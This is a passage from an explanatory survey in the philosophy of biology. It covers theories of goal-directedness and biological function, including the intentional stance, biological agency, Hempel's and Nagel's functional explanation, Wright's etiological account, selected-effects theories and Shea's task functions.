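The philosopher Frederick Adams proposed in 1979 that the position of a thermostat's dial represents its goal temperature. Tugby doubts this. People can read the dial, but the account requires the thermostat itself to represent a temperature whether or not anyone reads it. Such an account must also cover goals whose objects do not exist, such as finding the planet Vulcan, and philosophers have often regarded the ability to represent such things as a sign of a mind. If a thermostat has no mind, it may represent a temperature only metaphorically.

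Even if the dial represents something, it is unclear what, so the problem of multiple goals returns. In the example of the lamp beside the thermostat, the device's goal could be either a warm room or a warm strip. The owner takes "20" to mean the temperature of the room, but turning the dial only changes the temperature at which the strip closes the circuit. To show that the dial represents the room's temperature, a theorist would have to appeal to something else, such as what the manufacturer intended. For an animal's inner state, the theorist might appeal to what that state helped the animal's ancestors do.

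A tadpole's development is an even harder case for the view that something inside a system must represent its goal. Okasha notes that it is more controversial to say that genes represent an adult body than that brain states represent the world.

### The intentional stance

An observer who takes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett thought the only question was whether this is a useful way to study the system, and that it was a mistake to ask whether the system really has beliefs and desires or only behaves as if it did.

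The piping plover is a good subject for this approach. When a predator comes near its young, the bird pretends to have a broken wing and draws the predator away. Carolyn Ristau found that the display depends closely on where the predator is and how it moves. She argued that the best explanation is that the plover wants to lead the intruder away.

The stance can also mislead. *Portia* spiders hunt other spiders, and they take detours around obstacles even when they lose sight of their prey. Before setting off, they seem to study the terrain as if planning a route, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule, turning one way or another depending on whether they see horizontal lines. Okasha concludes that explaining the detour by the spider's beliefs and desires would be anthropomorphic and would hinder understanding of it. Dennett could reply that the hypothesis of a plan was useful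 because it led to a test. The test, however, counts against the plan but not the goal, since the spider still makes its way to its prey.

Okasha defends a version of the stance in evolutionary biology. Biologists may say that a female rat kills her malformed pups because she does not want to waste resources on them. They may mean only that natural selection favored the behavior because it saves resources, not that the rat has thought about it. Talking this way assumes that an animal's traits all serve a single end, its survival and reproduction, but sometimes they don't. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, so anyone who treats the infected ant as an agent with one goal will misunderstand its behavior.

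Okasha argues that because this assumption can fail, biologists learn something real about the organisms for which it holds. But a goal of this kind helps explain why the behavior evolved, not what makes the rat or the ant move.

### Direction from outside

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, argue that something outside a system always directs it toward its goal. On their theory, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger physical structure, which they call a field. For a bacterium swimming toward food, the field is the nutrient gradient in the water. The bacterium needs a way to detect the nutrients and a flagellum to swim with, but nothing inside it contains information about where the food is. Because the field extends over a large area, it can guide the bacterium from many starting points (plasticity) and put it back on course after it bumps into a grain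 of sand (persistence). Babcock and McShea therefore treat plasticity and persistence as signs of goal-directedness, not its definition.

Babcock and McShea use the word "field" very broadly, applying it to the ship noise that a torpedo follows, to gravity and even to an advertising campaign. A field can also lie inside an organism. Thyroid hormones circulate through the whole body and affect the heart, liver and brain, so they are external to the organs they direct though not to the animal. This lets Babcock and McShea say that direction is always external and still allow an animal to act independently of its surroundings. They explain human choices similarly, as the result of overlapping feelings that each push thought and action toward a different end.

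A bacterium in a perfectly uniform solution would have nothing to steer by, but a field alone does not determine what an organism will do in it. Loeb's caterpillars were strongly drawn to light only until they had eaten. The light was the same before and after, so the difference was in the caterpillars. Babcock and McShea could attribute the change to a field inside the animal, perhaps a hormone. But then an observer who wants to know what a caterpillar is seeking has to look inside it, as Mayr and Okasha thought.

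### Powers directed at ends

Tugby thinks that goals are real features of the world and that no description in other terms can replace them. In Scheffler's example, a dog would leave a cave if someone opened the door. This fact may be what makes leaving the dog's goal. Or the dog may be disposed to leave because leaving is already its goal, in which case the hypothetical behavior cannot be used to define the goal. Tugby suspects the second, and asks what about the dog makes it true that it would leave if the door were opened.

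Tugby's answer is that the dog has a certain power. A lump of salt can dissolve in water even if it stays dry forever. Philosophers who believe in powers regard this ability as a real property of the salt, not just a way of saying what would happen if it got wet. Tugby draws on the philosopher Nick Kroll's theory that a power is a state directed at an end. When something activates the power, either the end comes about at once or a process begins that would reach it if nothing interfered. Every power, including an electron's charge, has an end in this sense, but Tugby reserves "goal" for the ends of complex systems whose powers are plastic and persistent.

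This theory easily explains failure. Ehring's bird of prey, which regularly wounds its victims without killing them, can still have the power to kill if something keeps interfering. The theory also implies that there is a fact about the bird's goal, which is whatever its power is directed at. But this does not help an observer discover the goal, because the bird would behave the same way whether it had a power to kill that something always blocked or a power to wound that always succeeded. Tugby can reply, as Okasha did to Nagel, that he is explaining what a goal is, not how to detect one.

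A more serious objection is that "directed at an end" is no clearer than "power" or "goal". Critics also ask how the salt can be directed at an event that never happens. Tugby answers that the salt's power is directed at dissolving in general, an abstract type that exists even if nothing ever dissolves. This is a form of Platonism, which seems a strong assumption to make in order to explain a device as simple as a thermostat.

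Impossible goals are a further problem. Tugby thinks there may be abstract types for things that the laws of physics rule out, such as traveling faster than light, but finds it hard to see how there could be any for logical impossibilities. If there are none, someone trying to square the circle with ruler and compass has a goal but no power directed at it. One solution he considers is a separate account of intentional action, but then a single theory would no longer cover all goals.

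### How far ahead does the system look?

A theorist could grade systems by how far into the future their internal models reach, instead of deciding whether each system has a goal. One way to grade them uses the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Researchers who apply it describe an organism as having a model of its surroundings and trying to avoid sensations that are improbable under that model. The organism can avoid them by revising the model or by changing its surroundings.

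A cup of tea cools to room temperature without any model of what will happen to it. A person who finds the tea too hot can consider what would happen if she added milk or took a small sip, then choose between them. Evolution is like the tea, because it produces well-adapted species without comparing possible futures. By this standard, only systems that plan would have goals in the fullest sense.

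A scale like this removes the need for a sharp line between things with goals and things without them, and planning is surely an important difference between a person and a teacup. But behavior can prepare for the future without a model of it. A swallow that flies south in autumn avoids a winter that is still weeks away. If shorter days are enough to make it leave, it may have no representation of winter. A biologist would have to find out what the swallow's model contains before placing it on the scale, so using the scale still depends on knowing what a system represents. The free energy principle does not settle this, because researchers can use it to describe a very wide range of systems as if they had models.

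### The dispute over biological agency

Some biologists and philosophers now argue that all organisms, including bacteria, are agents. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, describe the philosopher Denis Walsh's version of this view. For Walsh, an organism is an agent if it can adjust which of its possible actions it takes according to the opportunities its surroundings offer for reaching its goals. He doesn't tie agency to any particular mechanism, just as a physicist can describe how thick a liquid is without describing its molecules.

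In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes that the concept of agency is scientifically respectable only if agency has a place among ordinary causes and biologists need the concept to explain something.

In *Biological agency*, a critique in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that biologists do not need the concept of biological agency. They recognize two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the other depends on mental representations, which only some animals with complex nervous systems have. They see no further kind that yeast, ferns and mammals share. Plasticity and persistence do not identify goal-directedness, since animals tend toward death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, yet no biologist thinks that death is their goal.

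They also argue that it does not help to say a wound heals because the organism is pursuing the goal of healing. An experimenter can block a signaling molecule and see whether the wound still closes, but cannot remove the organism's agency to run the same test. The appeal to agency also does not predict when healing will fail.

The science writer Philip Ball replied in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that this is a category error, because agency is something for biologists to explain by ordinary mechanisms, not a rival explanation. Chemists can describe photosynthesis in terms of absorbed light and moving electrons, but nobody gives up the concept as a result. Ball accepts that natural selection gave foxes the goal of catching hares, but that does not explain which way a particular hare will turn, or why a fox that is not very hungry decides against the chase. He hopes for a general theory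 of how organisms set goals and choose between them when they conflict.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Ball denies that agency is beyond mechanistic explanation, and DiFrisco and Gawne accept that goal-directed behavior exists and needs explaining. They still disagree about whether a fox and a single cell have enough in common for one theory to cover both.

Ball compares the fox to a "phage" pursuing a bacterium. The word usually refers to viruses that cannot steer and reach bacteria by drifting into them, so they better illustrate how easily people see pursuit where there is none. A white blood cell following a bacterium's chemical trail would suit Ball's argument better. Even so, the comparison with photosynthesis sets a high standard, because ferns and oaks capture light with much the same molecules, so biologists who study one learn about the other. Ball does not describe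 a comparable discovery about white blood cells and foxes.

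## Do functional and teleological statements explain anything?

DiFrisco and Gawne object that an organism's goal of healing does not explain why its wound heals. Philosophers of science raised a similar question about the parts of organisms in the 1950s. Biologists say that the heart beats in order to circulate the blood, and the philosophers asked whether such a statement explains why vertebrates have hearts. They had an exact standard of explanation to test it against.

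Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had set out that standard in 1948. On their account, to explain an event is to deduce its description from general laws and the particular conditions in which it happened. For example, when someone puts a mercury thermometer into hot water, the column drops briefly before it rises. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube containing mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws concern how heat travels and how much glass and mercury expand. The glass warms first and widens, so the mercury sinks. Then the mercury warms and rises, because it expands more than glass does. Anyone who knew the laws and conditions beforehand could have predicted both movements.

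Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from *nomos*, Greek for "law." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, Hempel's approach dominated the philosophy of science during his two decades at Princeton, from 1955. Explanations that didn't fit the model therefore looked defective.

### Hempel's argument about the heart

Hempel applied the model to functions in "The Logic of Functional Analysis" (1959). He first had to distinguish a function from other effects. A beating heart circulates the blood and also makes sounds, but physiologists don't consider making sounds one of its functions. Hempel argued that circulation is a function because it supplies the body with nutrients and removes waste, which the organism needs to work properly, while the sounds meet no such need.

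The remaining problem was to deduce that the heart is present. Applied to the heart, Hempel's argument, which Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, quotes in general form, goes as follows:

1. This vertebrate is working adequately in its present conditions.
2. In these conditions, it works adequately only if its blood circulates.
3. If it had a beating heart, its blood would circulate.
4. Therefore, it has a beating heart.

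The conclusion does not follow. The first two statements imply that the blood circulates, but the third means only that a heart would be enough for this, and something else might be too. By the same reasoning, if a kitchen is warm, is warm only if something heats it, and would be heated by a gas furnace, then it has a gas furnace, when in fact it might have an electric heater. Hempel knew that something other than a heart could also circulate the blood. Philosophers call such alternatives functional equivalents.

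Changing the third statement to "its blood would circulate *only if* it had a beating heart" makes the argument valid. But the new statement is false, because surgeons can keep blood moving with an artificial pump, and Hempel rejected this change. He could instead weaken the conclusion. If *I* is the class of all things that would make the blood circulate in these conditions, it follows that the vertebrate contains some member of *I*.

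How much a biologist can infer from the circulation of an animal's blood depends on how well she knows the class of things that circulate blood. If the class contains only hearts and artificial pumps, she can look for a surgical scar and, finding none, infer that the animal has a heart. But if she knows only that members of the class circulate blood, then, as Cummins points out, she can deduce that the animal contains something that circulates its blood, but not that it has a heart.

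Hempel also saw a problem with using functional statements to make predictions. To predict that an animal will have a beating heart next week, we must assume that it will be working adequately then, which is usually what is in doubt. A law that a certain kind of system regulates itself, developing whatever it needs within certain limits, would help. Some such laws are probably true. For example, when a surgeon removes one of a person's kidneys, the other usually grows and filters more blood. But these laws describe what systems do after a disturbance, and biologists have to establish them by experiment, because knowing that an organ is useful is not enough.

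None of this discredits the search for functions as a research method. McLaughlin (2000), in *Basic Positions in Philosophy of Science*, observes that a biologist can start with a structure, such as the mitochondria in a cell, and ask what it does, or start with a task, such as converting energy, and look for the structure that performs it. The dispute was over whether the function she finds also explains why the structure is there.

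### Nagel's translation

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel defended the kind of repair that Hempel had rejected. His example was the statement that the function of chlorophyll in plants is to enable them to perform photosynthesis, which he described as forming starch from carbon dioxide and water in sunlight. Nagel translated this as a statement about a necessary condition: plants perform photosynthesis only if they have chlorophyll. The translation provides a premise for a valid argument:

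1. Every plant with a certain organization, in a certain environment, performs photosynthesis.
2. If such a plant has no chlorophyll, it does not perform photosynthesis.
3. Therefore, such a plant has chlorophyll.

The premises don't mention purposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* quotes Nagel as writing that the content of a functional statement is "fully conveyed" by a statement of this kind. He thought the two differed only in emphasis, much as "the spark caused the fire" differs from "the fire was an effect of the spark." The functional statement draws attention to what chlorophyll does for the plant, and the other to what photosynthesis depends on.

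If teleological and non-teleological statements differ only in emphasis, physicists could restate their own laws in teleological terms. Nagel considered Boyle's law, using a gas at constant temperature that occupies 6 liters at 2 atmospheres and 4 liters at 3 atmospheres. Pressure times volume is 12 in both cases, so a physicist could say that the gas shrinks in order to keep the product constant. Physicists do not talk this way, which Nagel explained by arguing that functional language suits only the parts of goal-directed systems. His translation therefore relies on his account of those systems, including the independence condition that was supposed to exclude the marble in the bowl.

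In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, Ayala (1970) held that biologists could not do without teleological explanations, because natural selection is a mechanistic process that accounts for the existence of structures directed to ends. If he is right, Nagel's translation loses content as well as emphasis, since "Plants perform photosynthesis only if they have chlorophyll" does not imply that plants have chlorophyll *because* it makes photosynthesis possible.

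### Pumps, kidneys and heart sounds

Nagel knew that another substance might conceivably replace chlorophyll, but he was concerned with actual living things rather than logical possibilities. As far as anyone knew, he replied, green plants needed chlorophyll. Cummins answers that this defense fails for the heart, because surgeons have kept vertebrates alive with artificial pumps that circulate their blood.

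Cummins then tries to improve the defense by restricting the translation to normal circumstances. A vertebrate at the present stage of evolution, unaltered by surgery, probably does need a heart for its blood to circulate. But a person with two healthy kidneys does not need either particular one to remove waste from the blood, since the other would be enough. On Nagel's translation, therefore, neither kidney has the function of removing waste. Cummins imagines scientists who have discovered only the left kidney. On that translation, they would have been wrong to assign it any function, because of another organ they had not yet found.

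A defender of Nagel could apply the translation to the kidneys as a pair, since a person needs at least one. That gives the right result, but physiologists can group the kidneys this way only because they already know that both do the same job.

Heart sounds raise the opposite problem, because the translation assigns them a function they don't have. The sounds come mainly from the heart's valves closing. In vertebrates that have not had surgery, blood circulates only if the heart makes these sounds, so the translation implies that their function is to enable circulation. But a heart with silent valves would pump just as well. Nagel could exclude the sounds by requiring a part to help cause the process, as the word "enable" in his original statement suggests. However, "only if" does not express this requirement, so the translation leaves out part of what the functional statement means.

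Hempel's appeal to the needs of the organism does not fully solve the problem either, because a side effect can also be useful to the organism. Suppose a doctor hears an abnormal heart sound, finds a faulty valve and operates in time to save the patient. The sound has helped keep this patient's body working. Yet few people would say that hearts are for producing evidence for doctors, and hearts made sounds long before anyone listened to them with a stethoscope.

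### Charles Taylor and Denis Noble

Hempel and Nagel both assumed that a legitimate functional explanation must rest on laws that do not mention goals. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor rejected this assumption for behavior. He attacked behaviorist psychology and argued that understanding human beings requires treating them as having purposes. He also thought that other animals have needs, desires and emotions.

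According to Taylor, teleological laws are distinctive because under them behavior occurs when it is required for a goal. A cat hunting a mouse, for example, would do whatever catching the mouse requires, given the two animals' present positions and abilities. Such a law would not link each of the cat's movements to a particular sight or sound. Bennett, whose rule for identifying an animal's goal builds on this idea, calls a fact about what the goal requires an instrumental property of the animal.

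Taylor contrasted teleological laws with Newton's law of inertia, under which a body keeps moving in whatever direction it is already going unless a force acts on it. Under a teleological law, a system naturally tends toward a particular result. If an animal naturally tends to get food, for example, a special explanation is needed only when something prevents it from doing so. Taylor thought that whether animals and people obey such laws was an empirical question that the evidence had not settled.

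The physiologist Denis Noble objected in 1967 that any such law must have a non-teleological equivalent. Whenever the cat's situation requires it to turn left, the cat's brain and surroundings are in some physical state. A physiologist could therefore replace "the cat turns left when catching the mouse requires it" with a law that links the turn to that physical state. In *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, Noble (2022) recalls thinking that Taylor's view implied that behavior could differ without any difference at a lower level, which he found hard to accept as a physiologist.

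Taylor replied that there need not be a gap. If behavioral states B1, B2 and B3 correspond to neural states E1, E2 and E3, the behavioral states might form a pattern that explains what the animal does, while the neural states show no such order. Noble answered that in that case the validity of teleological explanation was a conceptual issue, not an empirical one, because both sides now accepted the same correlations between brain and behavior. In 2022 he still considered this an important clarification.

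A simple example suggests that part of the issue is still empirical. Suppose an animal and its food are on different squares in a row of ten, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 arrangements. Under Taylor's law, the animal moves toward the food in each of them. Noble's equivalent could be a list of 90 statements, each linking a physical state to a move. If the animal simply goes toward the stronger smell, one law about smell can replace the entire list. But if it uses smell in some arrangements, sight in others and memory in the rest, there may be no short physical law that covers them all. Adding an eleventh square creates 20 new arrangements, and Taylor's law predicts the animal's move in each of them, whereas the list of 90 does not.

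Biologists can find out whether an animal relies on a single mechanism or on several. Bennett uses this difference to judge teleological laws, which he considers worth having when they cover a range of cases that no single mechanistic law covers. By this standard, Noble was right that the physical counterparts exist, but they do not make Taylor's law redundant. The law is still not irreducible in the way Taylor hoped, since a biologist could explain each of the animal's moves without mentioning a goal.

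### Why a part is there and how a system works

The exchange between Taylor and Noble concerned behavior and left open what a function explains about an organ. Cummins argues that even a valid deduction of an organ's presence from its function would not explain why the organ is there. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and a building on level ground casts a 30-meter shadow, an observer can deduce that the building is 30 meters tall, but the shadow does not explain why it is that tall. Similarly, a botanist who sees that a plant is photosynthesizing can infer that it contains chlorophyll. Cummins points out that this inference is reasonable because chlorophyll helps explain photosynthesis, not because photosynthesis explains why the chlorophyll is there.

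An artifact's function can explain why it is there. Someone put the upright part of a sundial in place because its shadow shows the time. But suppose a stone fell from a ruined building, stuck upright in a mosaic floor, and people later began telling time by its shadow. Cummins allows that the stone might now have the function of showing the time, but this does not explain how it got there. He thinks the functions of hearts and chlorophyll likewise do not explain why they are there, since nobody put them there on purpose.

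Ayala's appeal to natural selection suggests that evolution could provide the missing connection between what an organ does and why it exists. Noble's account of the zoologist J. Z. Young illustrates this. Young discovered the squid's giant axon, a very thick nerve fiber that triggers the jet of water the animal uses to escape predators. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used this fiber to develop their mathematical model of the nerve impulse, which predicts that impulses travel faster along thicker fibers. When they won a Nobel Prize in 1963, Young reportedly compared the award to giving a prize to the typewriter instead of the author. Noble thinks Young meant that the fiber exists because squid needed to respond quickly to predators.

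A biologist who says that the function of the squid's giant axon is to trigger a rapid escape could be explaining why squid have such a thick fiber or how they escape so fast. Larry Wright took functions to explain why a part is there, while Cummins took them to explain how the system containing it can do what it does.

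## Does a part get its function from its history?

In "Functions" (1973), Larry Wright proposed that to state a part's function is to explain why the part is there. As Tugby sets out the definition, the function of X is Z if it meets two conditions:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Garson illustrates Wright's definition with windshield wipers, which are on a car because they remove water from the glass, and which remove it as a result of being there. The definition also fits hearts, because it allows either a manufacturer or evolution to explain why a part is there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, wrote that Wright's article reoriented the whole debate and that most later work refined its central idea.

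Wright's first condition separates a function from an accident. Hearts make sounds as a result of being there, but vertebrates do not have hearts because hearts make sounds. A wiper with a torn blade is on the car because wipers remove water, but it only smears the water, so strictly it fails the second condition, that removing water is a result of its being there. Wright's definition therefore allows for malfunction only if X and Z refer to wipers and their effects in general.

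### When a goal and a function differ

Wright also held that a behavior's function need not be its goal. In his view, the goal of the plankton that change depth is a constant level of light, while the function of the behavior is the benefit it brings, which he took to be a supply of oxygen. Okasha points out that the benefit is probably safety from predators, but the distinction between goal and function still holds.

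Okasha accepts that a behavior's function can be something that merely accompanies its goal, but doubts that it can be a further result of reaching the goal. Suppose a salmon swims to the stream where it hatched, and its eggs survive better there. If the eggs' survival helped the salmon's ancestors reproduce, so did reaching the stream. A biologist could call either one the function, and the choice is partly conventional.

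The plankton example may be less clear than it seems. If fish hunt plankton by sight, dim light itself protects them, so they are safe because they reach the right level of light. If the fish stay near the surface for some other reason, such as warmth, dim light only accompanies safety. The goal and the function clearly differ only in the second case.

### The gas leak and the stick

Christopher Boorse criticized Wright's definition in *Wright on functions* (1976). In his best-known counterexample, a scientist notices a leak in a hose that carries chlorine, but breathes the gas and passes out before he can repair the hose. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and it releases gas as a result of being there. It therefore meets both of Wright's conditions, but nobody would say that releasing gas is its function.

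Bedau's example is a stick that floats down a stream and lodges against a rock. The water flowing around the stick creates a backwash, which holds it against the rock. The stick stays there because it creates the backwash, and the backwash results from the stick being there, so creating the backwash is the stick's function by Wright's definition.

Both examples depend on an ambiguity in the word "there." The release of gas explains why this leak has lasted, but not how the hose came to leak. Similarly, if a doctor hears an abnormal heart sound and operates in time, the patient's heart is still beating partly because it made that sound. Wright's definition therefore wrongly counts making the sound as a function of the heart if "there" refers to why this patient still has a heart, but not if it refers to why vertebrates have hearts.

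### Reproduction and selection

Two philosophers excluded cases like the leak and the stick, which have no ancestors, by requiring that anything with a function have a history of copying. In a 1984 book, Ruth Millikan limited what she called proper functions to things that are in some sense reproductions of earlier ones, and to things those reproductions produce. This covers words and tools as well as organs. In Karen Neander's 1991 version, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that caused natural selection to favor the genes for it.

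As David Buller states the shared idea, a trait has the function of producing an effect if, at some time in evolutionary history, selection favored it over alternatives because it had produced that effect. Philosophers call this the selected-effects theory.

Zebra stripes illustrate the theory. According to Garson, the leading explanation for them is that biting flies avoid landing on striped surfaces. Suppose that 1 percent of a population has stripes, and that striped zebras leave 10 percent more offspring than plain ones because flies bite them less. If foals resemble their parents, striped zebras make up 54 percent of the population after 50 generations and 99 percent after 100. An effect of stripes, fewer fly bites, then helps explain why stripes are common, and every cause in the explanation comes before its effect.

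Garson thinks this explains why zebras in general have stripes, but not why a particular zebra, Amadi, does. Amadi has stripes because of the genes it inherited and how it developed. A trait can also have a function without being common. Among ruffs, a wading bird, about 1 percent of males look like females. Selection may keep them at that low frequency, but their unusual features still have functions.

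The theory also explains malfunction without relying on an ambiguity. A trait's history determines its function, even if its present condition prevents it from performing that function. If a zebra's stripes are too blurred to deter flies, deterring flies is still their function because selection favored stripes for that effect.

Vestigial traits are a problem for a theory that bases a part's function on selection at any time in the past. Tugby mentions the whale's pelvis and the eyes of certain fish that live in darkness. The distant ancestors of these fish had eyes because eyes let them see, so the fish's eyes would still have the function of seeing even though they no longer work. In 1994 Godfrey-Smith proposed that only recent selection determines function. On this view, the fish's eyes no longer have the function of seeing, because sight has not helped such fish for a long time. The whale's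 pelvis no longer has the function of supporting legs, but it may have another, because muscles that control the genitals attach to it.

The table applies three versions of the historical theory to the stripes. Each entry answers whether deterring flies is their function.

| Stage | Wright | Selection at any time | Recent selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mutation produces the first striped zebra | Arguably yes, if deterring flies has kept it alive | No | No |
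| Stripes have spread because flies avoid them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One zebra is born with a blurred coat | Yes, if "X" means stripes in general | Yes, and its stripes malfunction | Yes, and its stripes malfunction |
| The flies died out long ago | No, since stripes no longer deter them | Yes | No |

The recent-selection version gives the most plausible answers, but it leaves open how recent the selection must be. If the flies died out today, the stripes would lose their function gradually, with no particular generation in which it ended. Another problem is that a trait could lose its function by being too successful. Suppose every zebra has had stripes for a million years and no plain foal has been born in that time. Flies still avoid the stripes, but there has been no recent selection against plain zebras, so on this version the stripes have lost their function.

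Buller favors a weaker theory that avoids this result. It requires only that a trait's effect helped an organism's ancestors to reproduce, whether or not the trait had rivals. The stripes keep their function for as long as they deter flies. But the weaker theory no longer implies that stripes are common because they did better than something else, which was part of the original explanation.

New uses are harder to explain for every version that depends on evolution. Tugby reports Boorse's example of the sea turtle, which digs holes for its eggs with its flippers. If flippers first evolved for swimming, these versions imply that digging became one of their functions only after turtles with better flippers for digging had left more young. The flippers of the first turtles to dig this way would not have had that function, even though those turtles buried their eggs just as effectively. Tugby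 concludes that selection accounts for a large and important class of functions, but not for all functions.

### What did Harvey know?

In 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of natural selection, the physician William Harvey announced that the heart pumps blood around the body. Harvey evidently knew what the heart was for, but he could not have meant that selection had favored hearts for pumping. Boorse, Nagel and Wright all raised this objection to including natural selection in the meaning of "function."

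Millikan replied that such critics assumed a theory of functions should analyze what people mean by the word. She was offering a theoretical definition, like the statement that water is H₂O. People recognized water for thousands of years without knowing chemistry, and Harvey could likewise identify a function without knowing what made it one. Neander did aim to analyze a concept, but it was the one modern biologists use, which may differ from Harvey's.

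Both replies show that Harvey's ignorance does not refute the theory, but Millikan's comparison with water does not establish that it is true. Chemists tested samples of water and found that they had the same composition. The organs whose functions Harvey and his successors described share a history of selection, but nearly all of them also help the organism now. Harvey's success in identifying functions therefore does not show which of these two features makes something a function.

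### The duplicate in the swamp

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, assembling an exact copy of a man. The copy's heart pumps blood just as the man's does. But the copy has no ancestors and no history of selection, so according to the selected-effects theory its heart has no function. Boorse had earlier made a similar objection about lions that come into existence all at once.

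Many people find it hard to accept that the parts of a man's swamp-made copy have no functions because the copy has no history of selection. In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter describe the assumption that a function would have to exist now and do some causal work, which helps explain this reluctance. A history of selection does no causal work in this case, since the man and his copy behave identically even though only the man has that history.

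Defenders of the theory accept the result. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock. A stone that lightning assembled with the same composition as a piece of granite would not be igneous, because it never cooled from molten rock. Millikan can add that a theoretical definition does not have to match what people would say about imaginary cases, just as a liquid might look and taste like water without being water.

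The historical theory is harder to accept when a part is defective. Suppose lightning creates an exact copy of a man with a leaky heart valve. The theory implies that only the man's valve is malfunctioning, yet a surgeon would have the same reason to operate on both, since each will die without the operation. A defender can say that the leak is bad for the copy without being a malfunction. But Garson argues that much of biomedicine would be incoherent if parts could not malfunction, and this surgeon does not seem to need the concept. The example does not refute the theory, but it suggests that doctors need to know what a part does for the patient more often than they need to know its ancestry.

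### Selection within one lifetime

Selection can also occur within an individual's lifetime. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) proposes that a trait acquires a function when one of its activities causes it to reproduce or last better than others in a population. Neurons do not reproduce, but some connections between them outlast others because of what those connections do. An infant may try several cries and keep using the most piercing one because that cry brings its father. Garson thinks this kind of selection gives the connection or the cry a function that evolution did not supply.

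Such functions can conflict with evolved ones. Natural selection may have given the brain's reward system the function of pursuing food and sex, while experience gives the same system the function of pursuing cocaine. Garson accepts this conflict and points out that the older theory has similar ones, because selection among individuals and selection among groups can favor opposite behavior.

The main difficulty with dropping the requirement of reproduction is that rocks also outlast one another. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but resisting erosion is not the function of a rock's hardness. Garson first replied that selection takes place in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that scattered rocks don't affect one another in this way. Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile by the shore do, since the waves grind them together. Garson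 then required each member to interact with many others, not just its neighbors. Critics answered with the example of a rock tumbler, in which every rock may strike every other.

In Garson's latest version, the members of a population must be of the same type and help or hinder one another by using a common resource. Mice that share a food supply meet this condition, unlike rocks in a tumbler. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* objects to the phrase "of the same type." Different species also compete for food, and the paper argues that any principled account of types would let this competition create functions too.

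Crystals are a problem for both the old theory and Garson's revision. According to Garson, Bedau argued in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* (1991) that clay crystals can probably undergo natural selection under certain conditions. A crystal that splits can start new crystals with the same structure, so structures that split readily may spread. Yet a crystal that fails to split is not malfunctioning. Requiring reproduction does not exclude these crystals, and neither does requiring a common resource, since crystals growing in the same solution use up the same dissolved minerals.

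Brandon Conley argues that historical theorists can explain new functions without Garson's extension by using Millikan's idea of a derived function. Evolution has given the brain mechanisms whose function is to preserve useful connections. A connection preserved by such a mechanism gets its function from the mechanism's function, much as a key gets its function from the purpose of the machine that cut it. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, also defends Millikan's requirement, and regards functions that come only from lasting longer as marginal because they explain less. Eliminating some connections can explain which ones remain, but it does not make more of them, whereas reproduction made striped zebras common.

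### Shea's task functions

The theories of Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel looked for an outcome that a system reaches in many different circumstances, and they ignored how the system came to be that way. Selected-effects theories did the opposite. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines the two in what he calls a task function. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

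1. The system produces the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
2. The outcome has a stabilizing history, or someone designed the system to produce it.

An outcome can have a stabilizing history in three ways. Natural selection may have favored producing it, the individual may have learned from feedback to produce it, or producing it may have helped the organism survive. Shea expects these histories and robustness to occur together in nature, because evolution and learning tend to make an organism better at reaching outcomes that benefit it.

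Each condition rules out cases that the other allows. A marble returns to the bottom of a bowl from any side, but this has not helped an organism survive, and nobody need have designed the bowl for that purpose. Zebra stripes have the right history, but a coat does not adjust to the flies, so deterring flies is a function of the stripes but not a task function. Macfarlane's rats meet both conditions. They reached the food whether they had to swim or run, and they had learned the route by finding food there.

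History also helps us choose among goals that fit the same behavior. The designer of the thermostat with a lamp beside it meant it to warm rooms, so its goal is a warm room rather than a warm strip. But we cannot use history to distinguish outcomes that have always occurred together, such as catching mice and catching small animals that smell of mice. Shea allows that the content of simple representations may be somewhat indeterminate, so he does not need a single answer in every case.

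The duplicate is less troublesome for Shea's theory, which counts individual learning and survival as stabilizing histories. Suppose lightning assembles a copy of a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. At first the copy has no task functions. Once it has pressed the lever, eaten the food and stayed alive as a result, getting food begins to have the right kind of history. The copy could therefore acquire a task function after perhaps a few meals, whereas on Neander's theory functions would appear only in its descendants, after natural selection. Even before those meals, however, the copy looks for food just as flexibly as the original, for the same internal reasons.

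Ehring's bird of prey, which regularly tries to kill but only wounds, is a problem for Shea's robustness requirement. The selected-effects theory handles the case easily, because the bird's strike has the function of killing if its ancestors' strikes were favored for killing. On a strict reading of Shea's first condition, however, killing cannot be the bird's task function, because the bird never kills. Shea could count the results of birds of its kind instead of this bird's own, but he would then have to explain why an individual's own record matters when it learns but not when it fails.

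## Does a part get its function from what the system does now?

A physiologist could work out how the heart keeps alive the copy of a man that lightning made in a swamp, without knowing that the copy had no ancestors. Three theories define a part's function by what the part contributes now. In the causal-role theory, a part's function is whatever it does that helps explain an ability of the system containing it. The goal-contribution theory counts only what helps the system reach a goal. The organizational theory counts only what helps maintain a system that in turn maintains the part.

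### Causal roles

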